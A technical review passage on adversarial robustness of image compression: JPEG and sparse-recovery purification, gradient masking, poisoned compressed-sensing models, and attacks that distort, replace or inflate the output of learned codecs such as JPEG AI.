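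Compression can serve as purification, which means processing an input to remove an adversarial perturbation before passing it to a model. JPEG converts each block of 8 × 8 pixels into frequency values, divides each value by a step size and rounds the result. With a step size of 16, a value of 35 gives 2.19, which rounds to 2, and the decoder multiplies by 16 to get 32. If an attacker raises the value from 35 to 39, the quotient is 2.44, which also rounds to 2, so the decoder still gets 32 and the perturbation is gone.

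Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) ran an early test of this idea in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They reasoned that most image datasets consist of JPEG files and that a perturbed image is almost certainly not one that JPEG could produce, so compressing it again might push it back towards the kind of image the classifier was trained on. They attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier, with FGSM and then saved the images at JPEG quality 75.

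| Change to each pixel | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – |
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG undid most of the damage from the smallest attack but little of the damage from the larger ones, which were still barely visible. To test whether any noise of the same size would have the same effect, the team took the change JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled it among the pixels and added it to the attacked image. Accuracy fell from 23% to 7%, so the benefit depends on the kind of change JPEG makes and not only on its size.

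### Attacking through the codec

The FGSM attacker in that test did not account for JPEG. In the example above, an attacker who knows the step size can raise the value to 41 instead of 39. The quotient is then 2.56, which rounds to 3, so the decoder returns 48 instead of 32 and the change grows from 6 to 16.

Gradient descent alone does not find this change because rounding gives no useful gradient, which is also a problem when training a learned codec. Rounding here causes gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the gradients an attack relies on without making the classifier harder to fool.

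The usual remedy is backward-pass approximation. The attacker runs the real codec forwards to see what the classifier receives, but computes the gradient with a smooth function in its place. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which treats the codec's output as equal to its input. This is wrong in detail, but it reflects the fact that raising the input tends to raise the output, which is enough to get from 39 to 41. A neural network trained to imitate the codec can be a better substitute.

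According to Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) in *Keep It Real*, Shin and Song bypassed the JPEG defence entirely in 2017 by using a differentiable version of JPEG. Räber's team ran a similar comparison on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On JPEG-compressed images, a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy was 70.3% without an attack and 60.8% under an attack that ignored JPEG. When the attack used gradients from a trained imitation of JPEG, accuracy fell to 0.2%.

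Gradient masking can make an ineffective defence look strong. One proposed defence compresses and decompresses an image many times. When Räber and colleagues ran PGD through all 50 rounds of such a defence, accuracy stayed at 67.9%, but it fell to 7.1% when they computed the gradient through a single round. They also tested an undefended classifier on perturbations computed through 25 rounds, and its accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 80.6% on clean images. Those perturbations were almost harmless to begin with, so the defence had little to remove.

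The learned codec Hyperprior, which extends the design by Ballé and colleagues, gave an equally misleading result. An attack with exact gradients left accuracy at 78.7%, the same as without an attack. Replacing the gradients with random numbers worked about as well, probably because rounding has a zero gradient. An attacker who ignored the codec cut accuracy to 27.2%, and one who used an imitation of the codec cut it to 0.02%. An attack that becomes weaker with full knowledge of a defence is faulty, so its failure is not evidence that the defence is robust.

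### Sparse recovery with a guarantee

There is no proof that JPEG removes any of an attack, but sparse recovery has a proven bound on the error that remains. *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2019) uses sparse recovery to clean images before classification. It assumes that an image has only k large frequency coefficients. The defender receives the complete image, so there are as many measurements as pixels, but some of the measurements may be false.

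If the attacker changes only t pixel values, the attack is sparse too. The defender can then look for k frequency coefficients and t pixel corrections that together reproduce the received image, much as the decoder described earlier does for grossly corrupted measurements. The algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, starts with both lists at zero. In each round it adjusts them to reduce the mismatch with the received image, then keeps only the k largest coefficients and the t largest corrections.

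For an image with n pixels, the main guarantee requires

27 · c · k · t < n

where c is 1 for a Fourier transform and at least 2 for the cosine transform used in the experiments. After enough rounds, the error is at most τ times the length of the coefficients left out, however strongly the attacker changed the t values. This is a real advantage over JPEG, because a single pixel changed from black to white is no harder to remove than one changed slightly.

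The condition is strict, however. With c = 2 and one altered value per colour channel, a 32 × 32 image can have at most 18 large coefficients. Dhaliwal and Hambrook enlarged their CIFAR-10 images to 125 × 125 pixels so that they could use 275. At that setting, τ is about 81. If the omitted coefficients hold 1% of the image's energy, they have a tenth of its length. The bound then allows an error up to about eight times the length of the image, so even a completely black picture would satisfy it.

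For an attack with an l2 norm of at most η, the theorem limits the error to 6η. But the transform preserves lengths, so leaving the attacked image untouched gives an error of at most η. The bound doesn't show that recovery removes any of the attack.

A bound on the recovery error, even a tight one, guarantees the label only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within that distance of the original. An attack of length η that succeeds without a defence shows that the label changes within a distance η, so a guarantee that the error is at most 6η can't protect that image. The guarantee does protect the label if the image is exactly sparse and only a few pixels have changed, because the error then shrinks towards zero.

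In practice the defence did much better than its bounds guarantee. A one-pixel attack on the enlarged images reduced accuracy from 77.4% to zero, and recovery restored it to 71.8%. Two stronger attacks changed an average of 18 and 34 values in CIFAR-10 images, well beyond what the theorem covers. Recovery raised accuracy from 8.7% to 83.0% for one and from 2.7% to 63.2% for the other, compared with 84.9% on clean images. The classifiers had also been trained on sparse versions of their training images, which helped them classify the recovered images.

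All three attacks targeted the classifier without the recovery step. Dhaliwal and Hambrook argue that an attack through the recovery step appears difficult, and they suggest starting the recovery algorithm from random values to hinder one. Their theorem weakens this suggestion because the starting point's influence shrinks in every round, so after enough rounds the random values hardly affect the result. An attacker can also differentiate through the algorithm's rounds, as Genzel and colleagues did with total variation.

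A camera can also carry out the compression. In 2021, Kravets and colleagues built an optical defence around a single-pixel camera, in which one detector measures the light from a scene through a series of patterns. *Evaluating Compressive Sensing on the Security of Computer Vision Systems* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a defence against attacks in the physical world. To fool such a camera, an attacker has to alter the scene itself. If the patterns are secret, the measurements may miss much of the alteration, but an attacker who knows the patterns can design an alteration that the measurements capture, as in the earlier calculation for linear measurements.

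### Hidden and known reconstruction models

Cheng and colleagues measured how much this secrecy matters. They placed three learned compressed sensing systems in front of classifiers, each keeping about a tenth of the data:

- CSNet, a convolutional network that learns both the measurements and the reconstruction
- SDA, a small autoencoder
- ISTA-Net, an unfolding network that uses a classical measurement matrix

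They combined these with three classifiers (DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet) and three datasets (CelebA faces, CIFAR-10 objects and chest X-rays, all in greyscale). The attacker always knew the classifier and used PGD to change the image before compression so that the classifier would assign it a particular wrong class. The l∞ budgets were 0.005 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 and 13 grey levels out of 255.

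The table shows how the share of successful attacks changed, in percentage points, compared with the same attack on a classifier without compression. Each range covers the nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

| System | Hidden, budget 0.005 | Hidden, budget 0.05 | Known, budget 0.005 | Known, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSNet | −95 to −70 | −94 to −70 | −44 to −1 | −1 to 0 |
| SDA | −62 to −17 | −23 to 0 | −57 to 0 | −2 to 0 |
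| ISTA-Net | −94 to −71 | −96 to −81 | 0 to +25 | 0 |

If the attacker didn't know the system, CSNet and ISTA-Net stopped most attacks. If the attacker knew it, none of the three methods gave any real protection at the larger budget. At the smaller budget, CSNet and SDA still helped on faces and objects but hardly at all on X-rays, while ISTA-Net raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 by 20 to 25 points. One passage in the paper reports the opposite effects for the smaller budget, but the published figures and a later passage agree with the table above.

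This seems to happen because these systems enlarge and distort a perturbation more than they erase it. All three increased its average size, and ISTA-Net increased it 1.5 to 2 times as much as the others did. A perturbation computed without the system loses the pattern that would have misled the classifier, but one computed through the system can keep a harmful pattern and become more effective when enlarged.

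Cheng and colleagues conclude that more complex systems defend better when hidden from the attacker. SDA is by far the simplest of the three systems and was the weakest. But the systems also differ in training and design, so comparing only three can't isolate the effect of complexity.

The measure of success also overstates how well the defence works, because an attack counts as a failure whenever the classifier misses the attacker's chosen class, even if it picks another wrong one. A reconstruction so poor that the classifier guesses would therefore lower the success rate. The drop of up to 96 points shows that the attacker lost control of the classifier's output, but not that the classifier recovered the correct class.

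At the smaller budget, knowing about SDA helped the attacker surprisingly little. For DenseNet on faces, SDA lowered the attack's success rate by 61 points when the attacker didn't know about it and by 57 when the attacker did. SDA may block small changes, or PGD may have failed because SDA's gradients were unreliable. An attack that approximates SDA in the backward pass would help determine which.

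The team also tested simple filters against attackers who knew the compressed sensing system. Reducing the number of grey levels cut the attack success rate on faces by 61 to 64 points, while JPEG cut it by at most 3. However, the attackers did not account for these filters when computing the attack, so the larger drop may again come only from hiding a step from them.

### A poisoned reconstruction model

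Organisations often obtain such systems from outside suppliers, and a dishonest supplier doesn't need to alter any images. Cheng and colleagues retrained each system so that the classifier would label ordinary pictures of one class as another, for instance every airplane as a ship. The training penalised answers that didn't match these false labels, as well as visible damage to the reconstructed picture. Unlike the backdoors described in the first section, which need a hidden trigger in the image, this attack is meant to work on every picture of the chosen class.

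The table shows the percentage-point rise in the share of trigger images assigned to the attacker's class, averaged over the three classifiers.

| System | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSNet | 62 | 47 | 79 |
| SDA | 57 | 33 | 74 |
| ISTA-Net | 13 | 9 | 60 |

Accuracy on the other classes fell by less than 8 points in every case, and the average SSIM of the reconstructions fell by less than 0.03, so a routine quality check might miss the change. ISTA-Net was the least affected throughout, although the paper once describes it as the most vulnerable. Its structure follows a classical algorithm, which probably leaves less freedom to add misleading detail, but this helped little with the X-rays. Cheng and colleagues suggest that X-rays of different lung diseases differ only in subtle features, so a small change is enough to turn one into another.

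### Perturbations that need the codec

An attacker who knows the codec can also produce images that are fairly harmless until they are compressed. Sui, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Learned Image Compression-Resistant Adversarial Perturbations*, ran PGD through a learned codec and a ResNet-20 classifier on CIFAR-10, replacing rounding with a smooth approximation. The codec has six quality levels, and level 6 keeps the most detail. With a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps, accuracy after compression fell to 5.5% at level 6 and 18.8% at level 1. Without the codec, the classifier correctly classified 46.4% and 84.9% of the same attacked images, respectively.

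At level 6 the codec therefore caused many of the errors, and a check of the uncompressed upload would have missed them. The gap at level 1 is harder to interpret. Accuracy at level 1 was 49.6% under perturbations designed for level 6 with a budget of 4/255, and doubling the budget lowered it by less than 2 points. This suggests that coarse compression roughly halves the classifier's accuracy on these tiny images even without an attack.

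A perturbation designed for one quality level does the most damage at nearby levels. With a budget of 4/255, one designed for level 1 left accuracy at 87.2% on images compressed at level 6, so not knowing the quality setting makes an attack somewhat less effective. To overcome this, Sui and colleagues attacked two levels at once. They estimated how far an attack on each level also affects the others, and chose the pair that together best covered the range.

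This lowered average accuracy over all six levels to 46.8%, compared with 53.3% for randomly chosen pairs. Attacking level 5 alone gives an average of 49.1%, although that figure includes the case where the attacked codec is identical to the target. The chosen pairs also beat random ones by 7 to 8 points when the target was a codec of a different design. Keeping the quality level secret therefore makes an attack less reliable, but an attacker with a few similar codecs can make up much of the difference.

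### Codecs that invent texture

Räber and colleagues argue that realism makes it harder to attack a classifier through a codec. Realism is how closely the decoded images, as a group, resemble natural photographs. A codec trained only for small pixel errors tends to blur the leaves of a tree, while a realistic codec draws plausible leaves that may differ from the real ones. Developers train for realism by adding a reward for it to the usual training loss.

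The team tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet images that had first passed through one of several codecs. HiFiC is related to Hyperprior but produces more realistic images, while MRIC and CRDR have an adjustable realism setting. The last column gives ResNet-50's lowest accuracy under any of the team's attacks at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Codec | No attack | Attack that ignores the codec | Strongest attack tried |
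|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.65% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 49.4% | 12.2% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 57.4% | 21.1% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 21.18% |

They offer two reasons for the pattern. Realistic pictures contain fewer of the artefacts that confuse classifiers, and the invented detail may cover the attacker's perturbation. The comparison between Hyperprior and HiFiC is weak evidence for this, because Hyperprior also seems to keep much more of the original image. It lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean images by less than 2 points and lets more of an ordinary attack through. MRIC and CRDR are better tests because each codec runs at two realism settings.

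The size of the effect depends heavily on how many steps the attacker takes. Most of the attacks with exact gradients took only 10 steps, while the attack that broke Hyperprior took 100. In a separate test on 5,000 images, PGD ran for more steps against CRDR.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
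| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

At 8/255, most of the apparent robustness of high-realism CRDR disappears when the attack runs longer. At 4/255 and 400 steps, accuracy was still 31% of its clean value with high realism, compared with 17% with low realism, so higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the advantage of high realism. Even so, a classifier that gets 6.5% of images right is of little use with any codec.

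Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the advantage. They note that accuracy falls almost to zero as the attack budget grows, which would be unlikely if the gradients carried no information. They also measured how rough the classifier's loss is around attacked images. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.33 with low realism and 0.32 with high realism, so realism did not make it rougher. But it was only 0.05 without a codec, which suggests that both settings interfere with the attacker's search.

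Other results from the paper confirm that CRDR still masks gradients to some extent, as the team accepts. When the defence used high realism, gradients borrowed from a less realistic setting of CRDR worked better than the exact ones and lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 23.9% to 21.2%. At 16/255, an imitation network lowered it from 13.9% to 8.0%. A longer attack with borrowed gradients might therefore lower the figures in the last table further. The evidence supports a modest benefit from realism against the attacks tried so far, but does not show how much of that benefit would remain against a better attack.

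Diffusion models can produce even more realistic pictures, and some researchers use them for purification. They are very slow to run and therefore to attack. Räber and colleagues attacked one such defence, processing only about 16 images per day on a high-end graphics processor. Using 100 steps at 8/255 and starting from only 64 correctly classified images, they estimated an accuracy of about 20%. They describe this as only slightly better than high-realism CRDR, but CRDR reached 8.9% with the same budget and number of steps. The comparison is uncertain because the sample was small and the diffusion model's output is random.

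Training the classifier to resist attacks appears to work better than any of these codecs. Räber and colleagues attacked 11 leading robust classifiers with PGD at 8/255, and the classifiers scored between 39% and 51% without a codec. Many of them are much larger than ResNet-50, so training may not account for their whole lead over the codec defences. Putting CRDR in front of them lowered all 11 scores by 5 to 8 points under attack and by 1 to 3 points on clean images. The codec may discard details that robust classifiers have learned to use. Alternatively, their training may have fitted them too closely to clean images and images with PGD noise, so that they perform badly on anything else.

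## How can a barely visible change make a learned codec return the wrong image?

A small change to a photograph can push a learned codec's latent to values that were rare in the decoder's training. The decoder may then produce a severely damaged image, even though the change to the original was faint. An attacker who knows the codec can cause this damage fairly easily. Making the codec return a different picture takes far more computation and, so far, has required a larger change to the original.

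### Measuring the damage

Let x be the original image, x′ the attacked image, and C(x) the picture that comes out after encoding and decoding x. The attacker's basic objective is to

maximise ‖C(x′) − C(x)‖², with the mean squared difference between x and x′ at most ε

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.0001, a typical pixel changes by 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels out of 255. The PSNR between x and x′ is then 40 dB.

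Bychkov and colleagues use two scores for the damage. Let Q be any measure of similarity, such as PSNR. The amplification, which they write as Δ, is

Δ = Q(x, x′) − Q(C(x), C(x′))

It is positive if the codec enlarged the attacker's change and negative if it reduced it. The fidelity loss, which they write as δ, is

δ = Q(x, C(x)) − Q(x′, C(x′))

It shows how much worse the codec reproduces the attacked image than the clean one.

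Suppose the PSNR is 40 dB between the two inputs and 28 dB between the two reconstructions. The amplification is 12 dB, so the codec made the typical pixel change four times as large. If the codec reproduces the clean image at 35 dB and the attacked image at 27 dB, the fidelity loss is 8 dB.

The fidelity loss can be high even when the codec works correctly. If the attacker adds noise with a typical size of 0.05 and the codec removes all of it, the receiver sees the same picture as without the attack. But that picture differs from the noisy input, so the second PSNR falls to about 25.5 dB and the fidelity loss is 9.5 dB.

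The same score makes coarse codecs look more robust than they are. If the codec reproduces the clean image at only 25 dB, the attack in the first example, which moved the reconstruction by 28 dB, lowers fidelity by only about 1.9 dB, even though the amplification is still 12 dB.

Amplification can be a misleading measure of harm when the attacker's change is tiny. One attack in the benchmark had a PSNR amplification of 13 to 36 dB on every codec, but an SSIM amplification of 0.01 or less on almost all of them. Its perturbations were probably so small that they did little harm even after the codec enlarged them.

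### Spoiling the picture

Early attacks on generative autoencoders used tiny images, such as handwritten digits. Chen and Ma (2021) made the first systematic study of attacks on learned codecs using full-size photographs in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, which a journal published in 2023. They attacked eight codec designs on the Kodak collection, a standard set of 24 photographs, and allowed the attacker a change of 40 dB.

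The fast threshold-constrained distortion attack (FTDA) checks the size of the perturbation at every step. If the perturbation exceeds the budget, the step shrinks it. Otherwise, the step increases the difference between the two reconstructions. The main comparison used 1,000 steps per image.

The table shows the average amplification in PSNR for the five designs tested with two training losses. MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales.

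| Codec | Trained for squared error | Trained for MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2016 | 14.0 dB | 20.6 dB |
| Hyperprior | 11.4 dB | 16.5 dB |
| Minnen | 10.4 dB | 15.0 dB |
| Cheng2020 | 18.3 dB | 14.0 dB |
| NLAIC | 10.2 dB | 15.0 dB |

These codecs amplified the typical pixel change by a factor of 3 to 11, and the other three designs fell within the same range. By contrast, the codecs reduced random noise of the same size. The output was still distorted when the attacker's mean squared change was ten times smaller, at 50 dB. At ten times the usual size, the change became visible in the input.

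Chen and Ma recorded the range of values in each channel of a codec's latent over 10,000 training images. Attacked images pushed some channels far outside that range, especially channels that ordinary photographs hardly use.

Information loss in the encoder is probably not the only cause. InvCompress, a codec built around an invertible network, still amplified the change by 13 dB. Chen and Ma suspect the additional layers before and after the invertible network. These layers are not invertible in the same way.

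A perturbation computed for one photograph did similar damage when added to others. An attacker could therefore compute one perturbation and apply it to many pictures. However, perturbations transferred poorly between codecs with different architectures, so the attacker's perturbation would have to suit the codec in use.

Chen and Ma also tried to make the codec return particular content. On small images of handwritten digits, they made the reconstruction resemble a different digit. On street scenes, they focused on the licence plate and brought its characters closer to a chosen target. They also allowed some change around the plate, because each output pixel depends on a neighbourhood of input pixels. This made the attack more effective without a larger change to the plate itself. For the plates, they give only example pictures, which do not show how often the attack succeeds.

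### Which codecs are weakest?

Bychkov and colleagues released their benchmark in June 2025 and revised it in March 2026. It covers 10 types of codec in 47 variants, with 8 attacks and 6 objectives, and took about 25,000 GPU hours.

One of its objectives, which Chen and Ma used, is the distance between the two reconstructions. Another, the reconstruction objective, is the distance between the attacked image and its own reconstruction, ‖C(x′) − x′‖. Bychkov and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction objective harms image quality most, particularly when it is computed from brightness alone.

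That conclusion depends on which score is used. The reconstruction objective directly increases the difference that fidelity loss measures, and it also rewards an attacker for adding noise that the codec removes. The ranking reverses for amplification in VMAF, a quality score from 0 to 100 trained to match human ratings. On all 13 designs compared, attacks that maximized the distance between reconstructions caused more amplification than attacks that used the reconstruction objective.

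The choice of objective probably also explains why the two studies' results for Hyperprior differ so much. Chen and Ma measured an amplification of 11.4 dB, while the average in the benchmark under the reconstruction objective was between −1.3 and −2.5 dB, which means the codec reduced the attacker's changes.

Generative codecs were among the least robust. Under the reconstruction objective, the average amplification in VMAF ranged from 2.8 points for MBT-2018, a small conventional design, to 40.1 for CDC, which decodes with a diffusion model. It was 15.6 for HiFiC and 15.2 for QRes-VAE, which Bychkov and colleagues also count as generative because it builds the picture from several layers of latents.

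In the previous section, codecs that produce more realistic images gave classifiers some protection. The two results are compatible because the attackers had different goals. If a codec generates plausible leaves to fill in a tree, an attack can make it generate different ones, which lowers its similarity scores, but a classifier still recognises the tree.

Bychkov and colleagues suggest that a small change can shift the latent of the whole image in a generative codec but has a more local effect in other codecs. They did not test this directly. They compared QRes-VAE with ELIC, a conventional codec with a similar number of parameters, to separate the effect of design from that of size. QRes-VAE did worse under the reconstruction objective (15.2 against 11.9 points), but ELIC did slightly worse when the attacker maximised the distance between reconstructions (16.5 against 15.7). This comparison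 gives little support to the idea that generative design is itself the problem.

Larger codecs tended to be easier to attack. The rank correlation between a codec's number of parameters and the average effect of the attacks on it was 0.724, where 1 would mean that ranking the codecs by size and by attack effect gives the same order. The reported p-value is below 10⁻⁸, but its calculation seems to treat all variants as independent, even though many are versions of the same design.

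Bychkov and colleagues argue that extra parameters create more paths for an attack to exploit, but their data can't distinguish this from other causes. Within a family, the variants for higher bit rates usually have more parameters and also keep more fine detail. Across families, the largest codecs tend to be generative. A better test would be to train one design at several sizes, with the same data and bit rate.

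They also describe the low-rate variants in each family as the most robust, because strong compression blurs away part of the perturbation. The table compares four designs at their lowest and highest bit rates, with results averaged over all attacks that use the reconstruction objective. JPEG AI appears twice because it has a base mode and a more complex high mode.

| Codec | Fidelity loss in PSNR, lowest rate | Fidelity loss in PSNR, highest rate | Amplification in VMAF, lowest rate | Amplification in VMAF, highest rate |
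|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 2.2 dB | 5.1 dB | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| ELIC | 2.0 dB | 5.6 dB | 17.2 | 3.9 |
| JPEG AI, base mode | 2.4 dB | 7.7 dB | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| JPEG AI, high mode | 2.3 dB | 10.3 dB | 16.9 | 1.4 |
| Cheng2020 | 2.4 dB | 11.1 dB | 3.9 | 26.7 |

The low-rate variant is always steadier when measured by fidelity loss, but part of that advantage comes from its poorer reproduction of clean images. When measured by amplification in VMAF, the low-rate variant is steadier only for Cheng2020. Chen and Ma also found more damage at higher bit rates when they measured amplification in PSNR, but this pattern doesn't hold for every design and score.

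QRes-VAE's robustness doesn't follow a simple trend with rate either. Its amplification in VMAF was 17.4 at the lowest of three rates, 3.5 at the middle rate and 24.7 at the highest. The middle-rate version was about as robust as Hyperprior, so a codec's family alone is a poor guide to its robustness.

The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of score. On the highest-rate version of QRes-VAE, FTDA had an SSIM amplification of 0.72, while PGD with the same objective had −0.11, so a developer who ran only PGD would have concluded that the codec was safe. But FTDA was unusually weak on one version of Cheng2020. Bychkov and colleagues suspect that attacks which keep only the sign of the gradient work faster on some codecs but miss the right direction on others.

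Perturbations transferred well between variants of the same design, particularly from lower to higher bit rates, so an attacker may not need to know the exact quality setting. They also transferred to some extent between designs. The two black-box attacks that did negligible damage had 10,000 queries per image, so a very small number of queries does not explain their failure.

Distorting the decoded image did not necessarily make it much harder for software to classify. For all but one codec variant, the attacks changed a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on the decoded images by less than 7 percentage points. The exception was again the highest-rate QRes-VAE, where accuracy fell by 18.7 points. These figures don't contradict the much larger drops in the previous section, because the attackers here were trying to distort the picture, not to fool the classifier.

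### JPEG AI

JPEG AI matters more than most research codecs because it is an international standard. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024) is the first large-scale test of its robustness, with attacks on three development versions (4.1, 5.1 and 6.1) in both modes. The high mode uses a more elaborate probability model and a decoder with attention, which improves compression but takes more computation.

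JPEG AI also has optional filters and other tools around its core network. Kovalev and colleagues designed their attacks against the core alone to make the gradients easier to compute, then measured the damage with and without the tools. An attack designed against the core and tools together might do more damage to the complete codec.

The earlier paper uses Δ for the fidelity loss, which the later benchmark calls δ, so Δ values from the two papers are different quantities.

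The later benchmark includes version 7.1. Averaged over bit rates, both modes fall in the middle of the 13 designs, with a VMAF amplification of 7.7 points for the high mode and 9.7 for the base mode. But the high mode at its highest rate ranks second best of all variants on VMAF amplification and second worst on SSIM fidelity loss for the same attacks, so it would be misleading to call this variant robust or fragile based on either score alone.

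Averages over attacks also understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. For this version, the average amplification in PSNR was 5.6 dB, but one attack reached 11.1 dB. The attack with tiny perturbations reached 15.0 dB, but its amplification in SSIM was only 0.001.

JPEG AI can also fail without an attacker. Bychkov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tsereh and colleagues that found severe artefacts on certain natural photographs, and some of these artefacts resemble the results of an attack. A photographer could therefore trigger such a failure by accident, although these examples don't show how often that happens.

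Repeated compression causes similar problems in other codecs. Chen and Ma compressed photographs 50 times with Hyperprior and saw severe distortions, some closely resembling those from their attacks. JPEG did not produce comparable distortions. People often edit and share the same picture many times, so this weakness could matter even without an attack.

### Replacing the whole picture

In *Control Your View*, from May 2026, Liang and colleagues tried to make a codec turn one full-size photograph into another. The attacker chooses a target picture t and searches for a perturbation d that minimises

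‖C(x + d) − t‖²

while no pixel value may change by more than ε. This is much harder than spoiling a picture. A Kodak photograph has about 1.2 million colour values, and the reconstruction has to match the target at all of them.

PGD usually works very well when the attacker knows the system, but it tends to get stuck on a codec because a codec nearly copies its input. For example, a pixel might have a value of 0.2 in the source image and 0.7 in the target image, with a budget of 0.08. The codec's output rises by about as much as its input, so the gradient favours raising the pixel's value. PGD raises it to 0.28, the budget's limit, and the codec returns about 0.28. The gradient still points upwards, so PGD keeps the pixel at that limit.

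When this happens at every pixel, the attacked image looks like the source with a faint watermark of the target over it. Liang and colleagues call this the lazy example. The codec reproduces the watermark faithfully, and the receiver still sees the source.

They divide all possible images into two regions. In the identity region, the codec's output differs from its input by much less than the source differs from the target. The amplification region contains all other images. A successful adversarial image must be in the amplification region, because the codec changes images in the identity region too little to turn them into the target. This follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't tell an attacker how to find such an image.

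Liang and colleagues describe a successful search in three stages:

1. In the lazying stage, the perturbation quickly approaches the watermark.
2. In the oscillating stage, it moves around near the watermark until it finds a way into the amplification region.
3. In the refining stage, it moves away from the watermark and adjusts the details so that the output approaches the target.

To follow these stages, they measured the cosine similarity between the perturbation and the watermark, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. On the LALIC codec, with a step size of 0.01, the similarity rose to 0.82 by step 17 and was still 0.78 at step 93. It then fell to 0.27 by step 300 and 0.21 by step 500. The search had entered the amplification region, but its steps were too large for it to settle on a good result there.

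With steps of 0.005, the similarity peaked at 0.82 and was still 0.74 after 500 steps, so the search never moved past the watermark. The search needs large steps to leave the identity region, then small steps to refine the result. The traces come from one pair of pictures and one random starting point, so the timing of the stages may vary.

The attacker starts with large steps and halves them after every fifth of the run, so a starting step of 0.01 falls to 0.000625 in the last fifth. This schedule brought the reconstruction 3 to 4 dB closer to the target than a fixed step size did on the four codecs tested. The rate of decay mattered much less. Dividing the step by 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 each time gave results within 1 dB of each other on each codec.

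The codecs were LALIC (2025), DCAE (2025), CCA (2024) and HiFi-VRIC (2022). Two Kodak photographs, one for each orientation, served as targets and the other 22 as sources. The table shows results for a budget of 0.10, while the main comparison with ordinary PGD used 0.08. CLIP similarity compares the content of two pictures using a network trained on images and captions. The last two columns show the results of saving the attacked image as a quality-90 JPEG before the learned codec processed it.

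| Codec | Steps | PSNR to target | CLIP similarity to target | PSNR after JPEG, attacker ignores it | PSNR after JPEG, attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LALIC | 1,500 | 23.2 dB | 0.81 | 12.2 dB | 19.9 dB |
| DCAE | 40,000 | 20.1 dB | 0.71 | 12.2 dB | 15.0 dB |
| CCA | 40,000 | 18.1 dB | 0.68 | 12.4 dB | 14.0 dB |
| HiFi-VRIC | 5,000 | 21.9 dB | 0.84 | 11.9 dB | 17.0 dB |

A PSNR of 20 dB means a typical error of about 25 grey levels. In the better cases, the receiver can recognise the target picture, but the decoded image is far from a clean copy. At about 12 dB, the attack has failed completely.

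Mild JPEG compression was enough to make the replacement attack fail on all four codecs when the attacker had not planned for the compression. Planning for it restored much of the attack's effect on LALIC, some on HiFi-VRIC and little on the other two. Many websites recompress uploads, so the attack may often fail without any deliberate defence.

The attack has other practical limits. Liang and colleagues note that it depends on the random starting point and that attacking a single picture can take almost as much computation as training a small model. The attack also made the compressed files several times larger. For HiFi-VRIC, encoding did not finish within five minutes, so a receiver might never get the replaced picture.

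It is also doubtful that the change to the source is barely visible. A budget of 0.08 lets each value change by about 20 grey levels, and a budget of 0.10 by about 25. If every value changed by the full amount, the PSNR between the source and the attacked image would be 21.9 dB for the first budget and 20 dB for the second. Chen and Ma kept it at 40 dB, which means a much smaller change. The actual changes may be smaller than the limit, but the evidence on visibility is example pictures rather than a test with viewers.

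In these pictures, the watermark of the target was clearest with small budgets and short runs. It faded or disappeared with larger budgets and longer runs, because the search had moved further from the lazy example. A smaller budget is therefore not automatically stealthier, since its perturbation may have a recognisable pattern.

### Hiding the change

Other researchers try to place the perturbation where people are less likely to notice it. *T-MLA* (2025, published in a journal in 2026), an attack by Kalmykov and colleagues, changes an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels, so the attacker can control the change separately at coarse and fine scales. According to Liang and colleagues, the perturbation is meant to be hard to detect in both the picture and its frequency spectrum. They also mention a 2024 attack that changes only fine detail in the colour channels, to which human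 vision is less sensitive than to brightness.

A change hidden in fine detail may have less effect, because codecs discard much of that detail. The benchmark includes SSAH, an attack that adds its perturbation at high frequencies. On all six variants of HiFiC and CDC, SSAH had less amplification in SSIM than FTDA. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the choice of frequencies caused the difference.

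## Can an attacker inflate the file or make two images share one bitstream?

An attacker who knows the codec can do both. A modest change to a photograph can make its compressed file many times larger, and a larger change can give two quite different pictures the same bitstream (a collision). Inflation worked to some extent on every learned codec in the studies below, and best on those with elaborate probability models. Collisions have so far succeeded only on fairly simple codecs at low quality settings.

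### What a latent value costs

If the probability model assigns a value the probability p, the entropy coder spends about −log₂ p bits on it. A value with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. Many codecs predict each latent value with a Gaussian curve, and the probability of an integer is the area under the curve within half a step on either side. For a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5:

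p(0) = area from −0.5 to 0.5 ≈ 0.683, which costs 0.55 bits

p(3) = area from 2.5 to 3.5 ≈ 0.00000029, which costs 21.7 bits

A 3 therefore takes as many bits as 39 zeros. If an attacker changes 100 zeros to threes in a latent of 10,000 zeros, the file grows by 38%.

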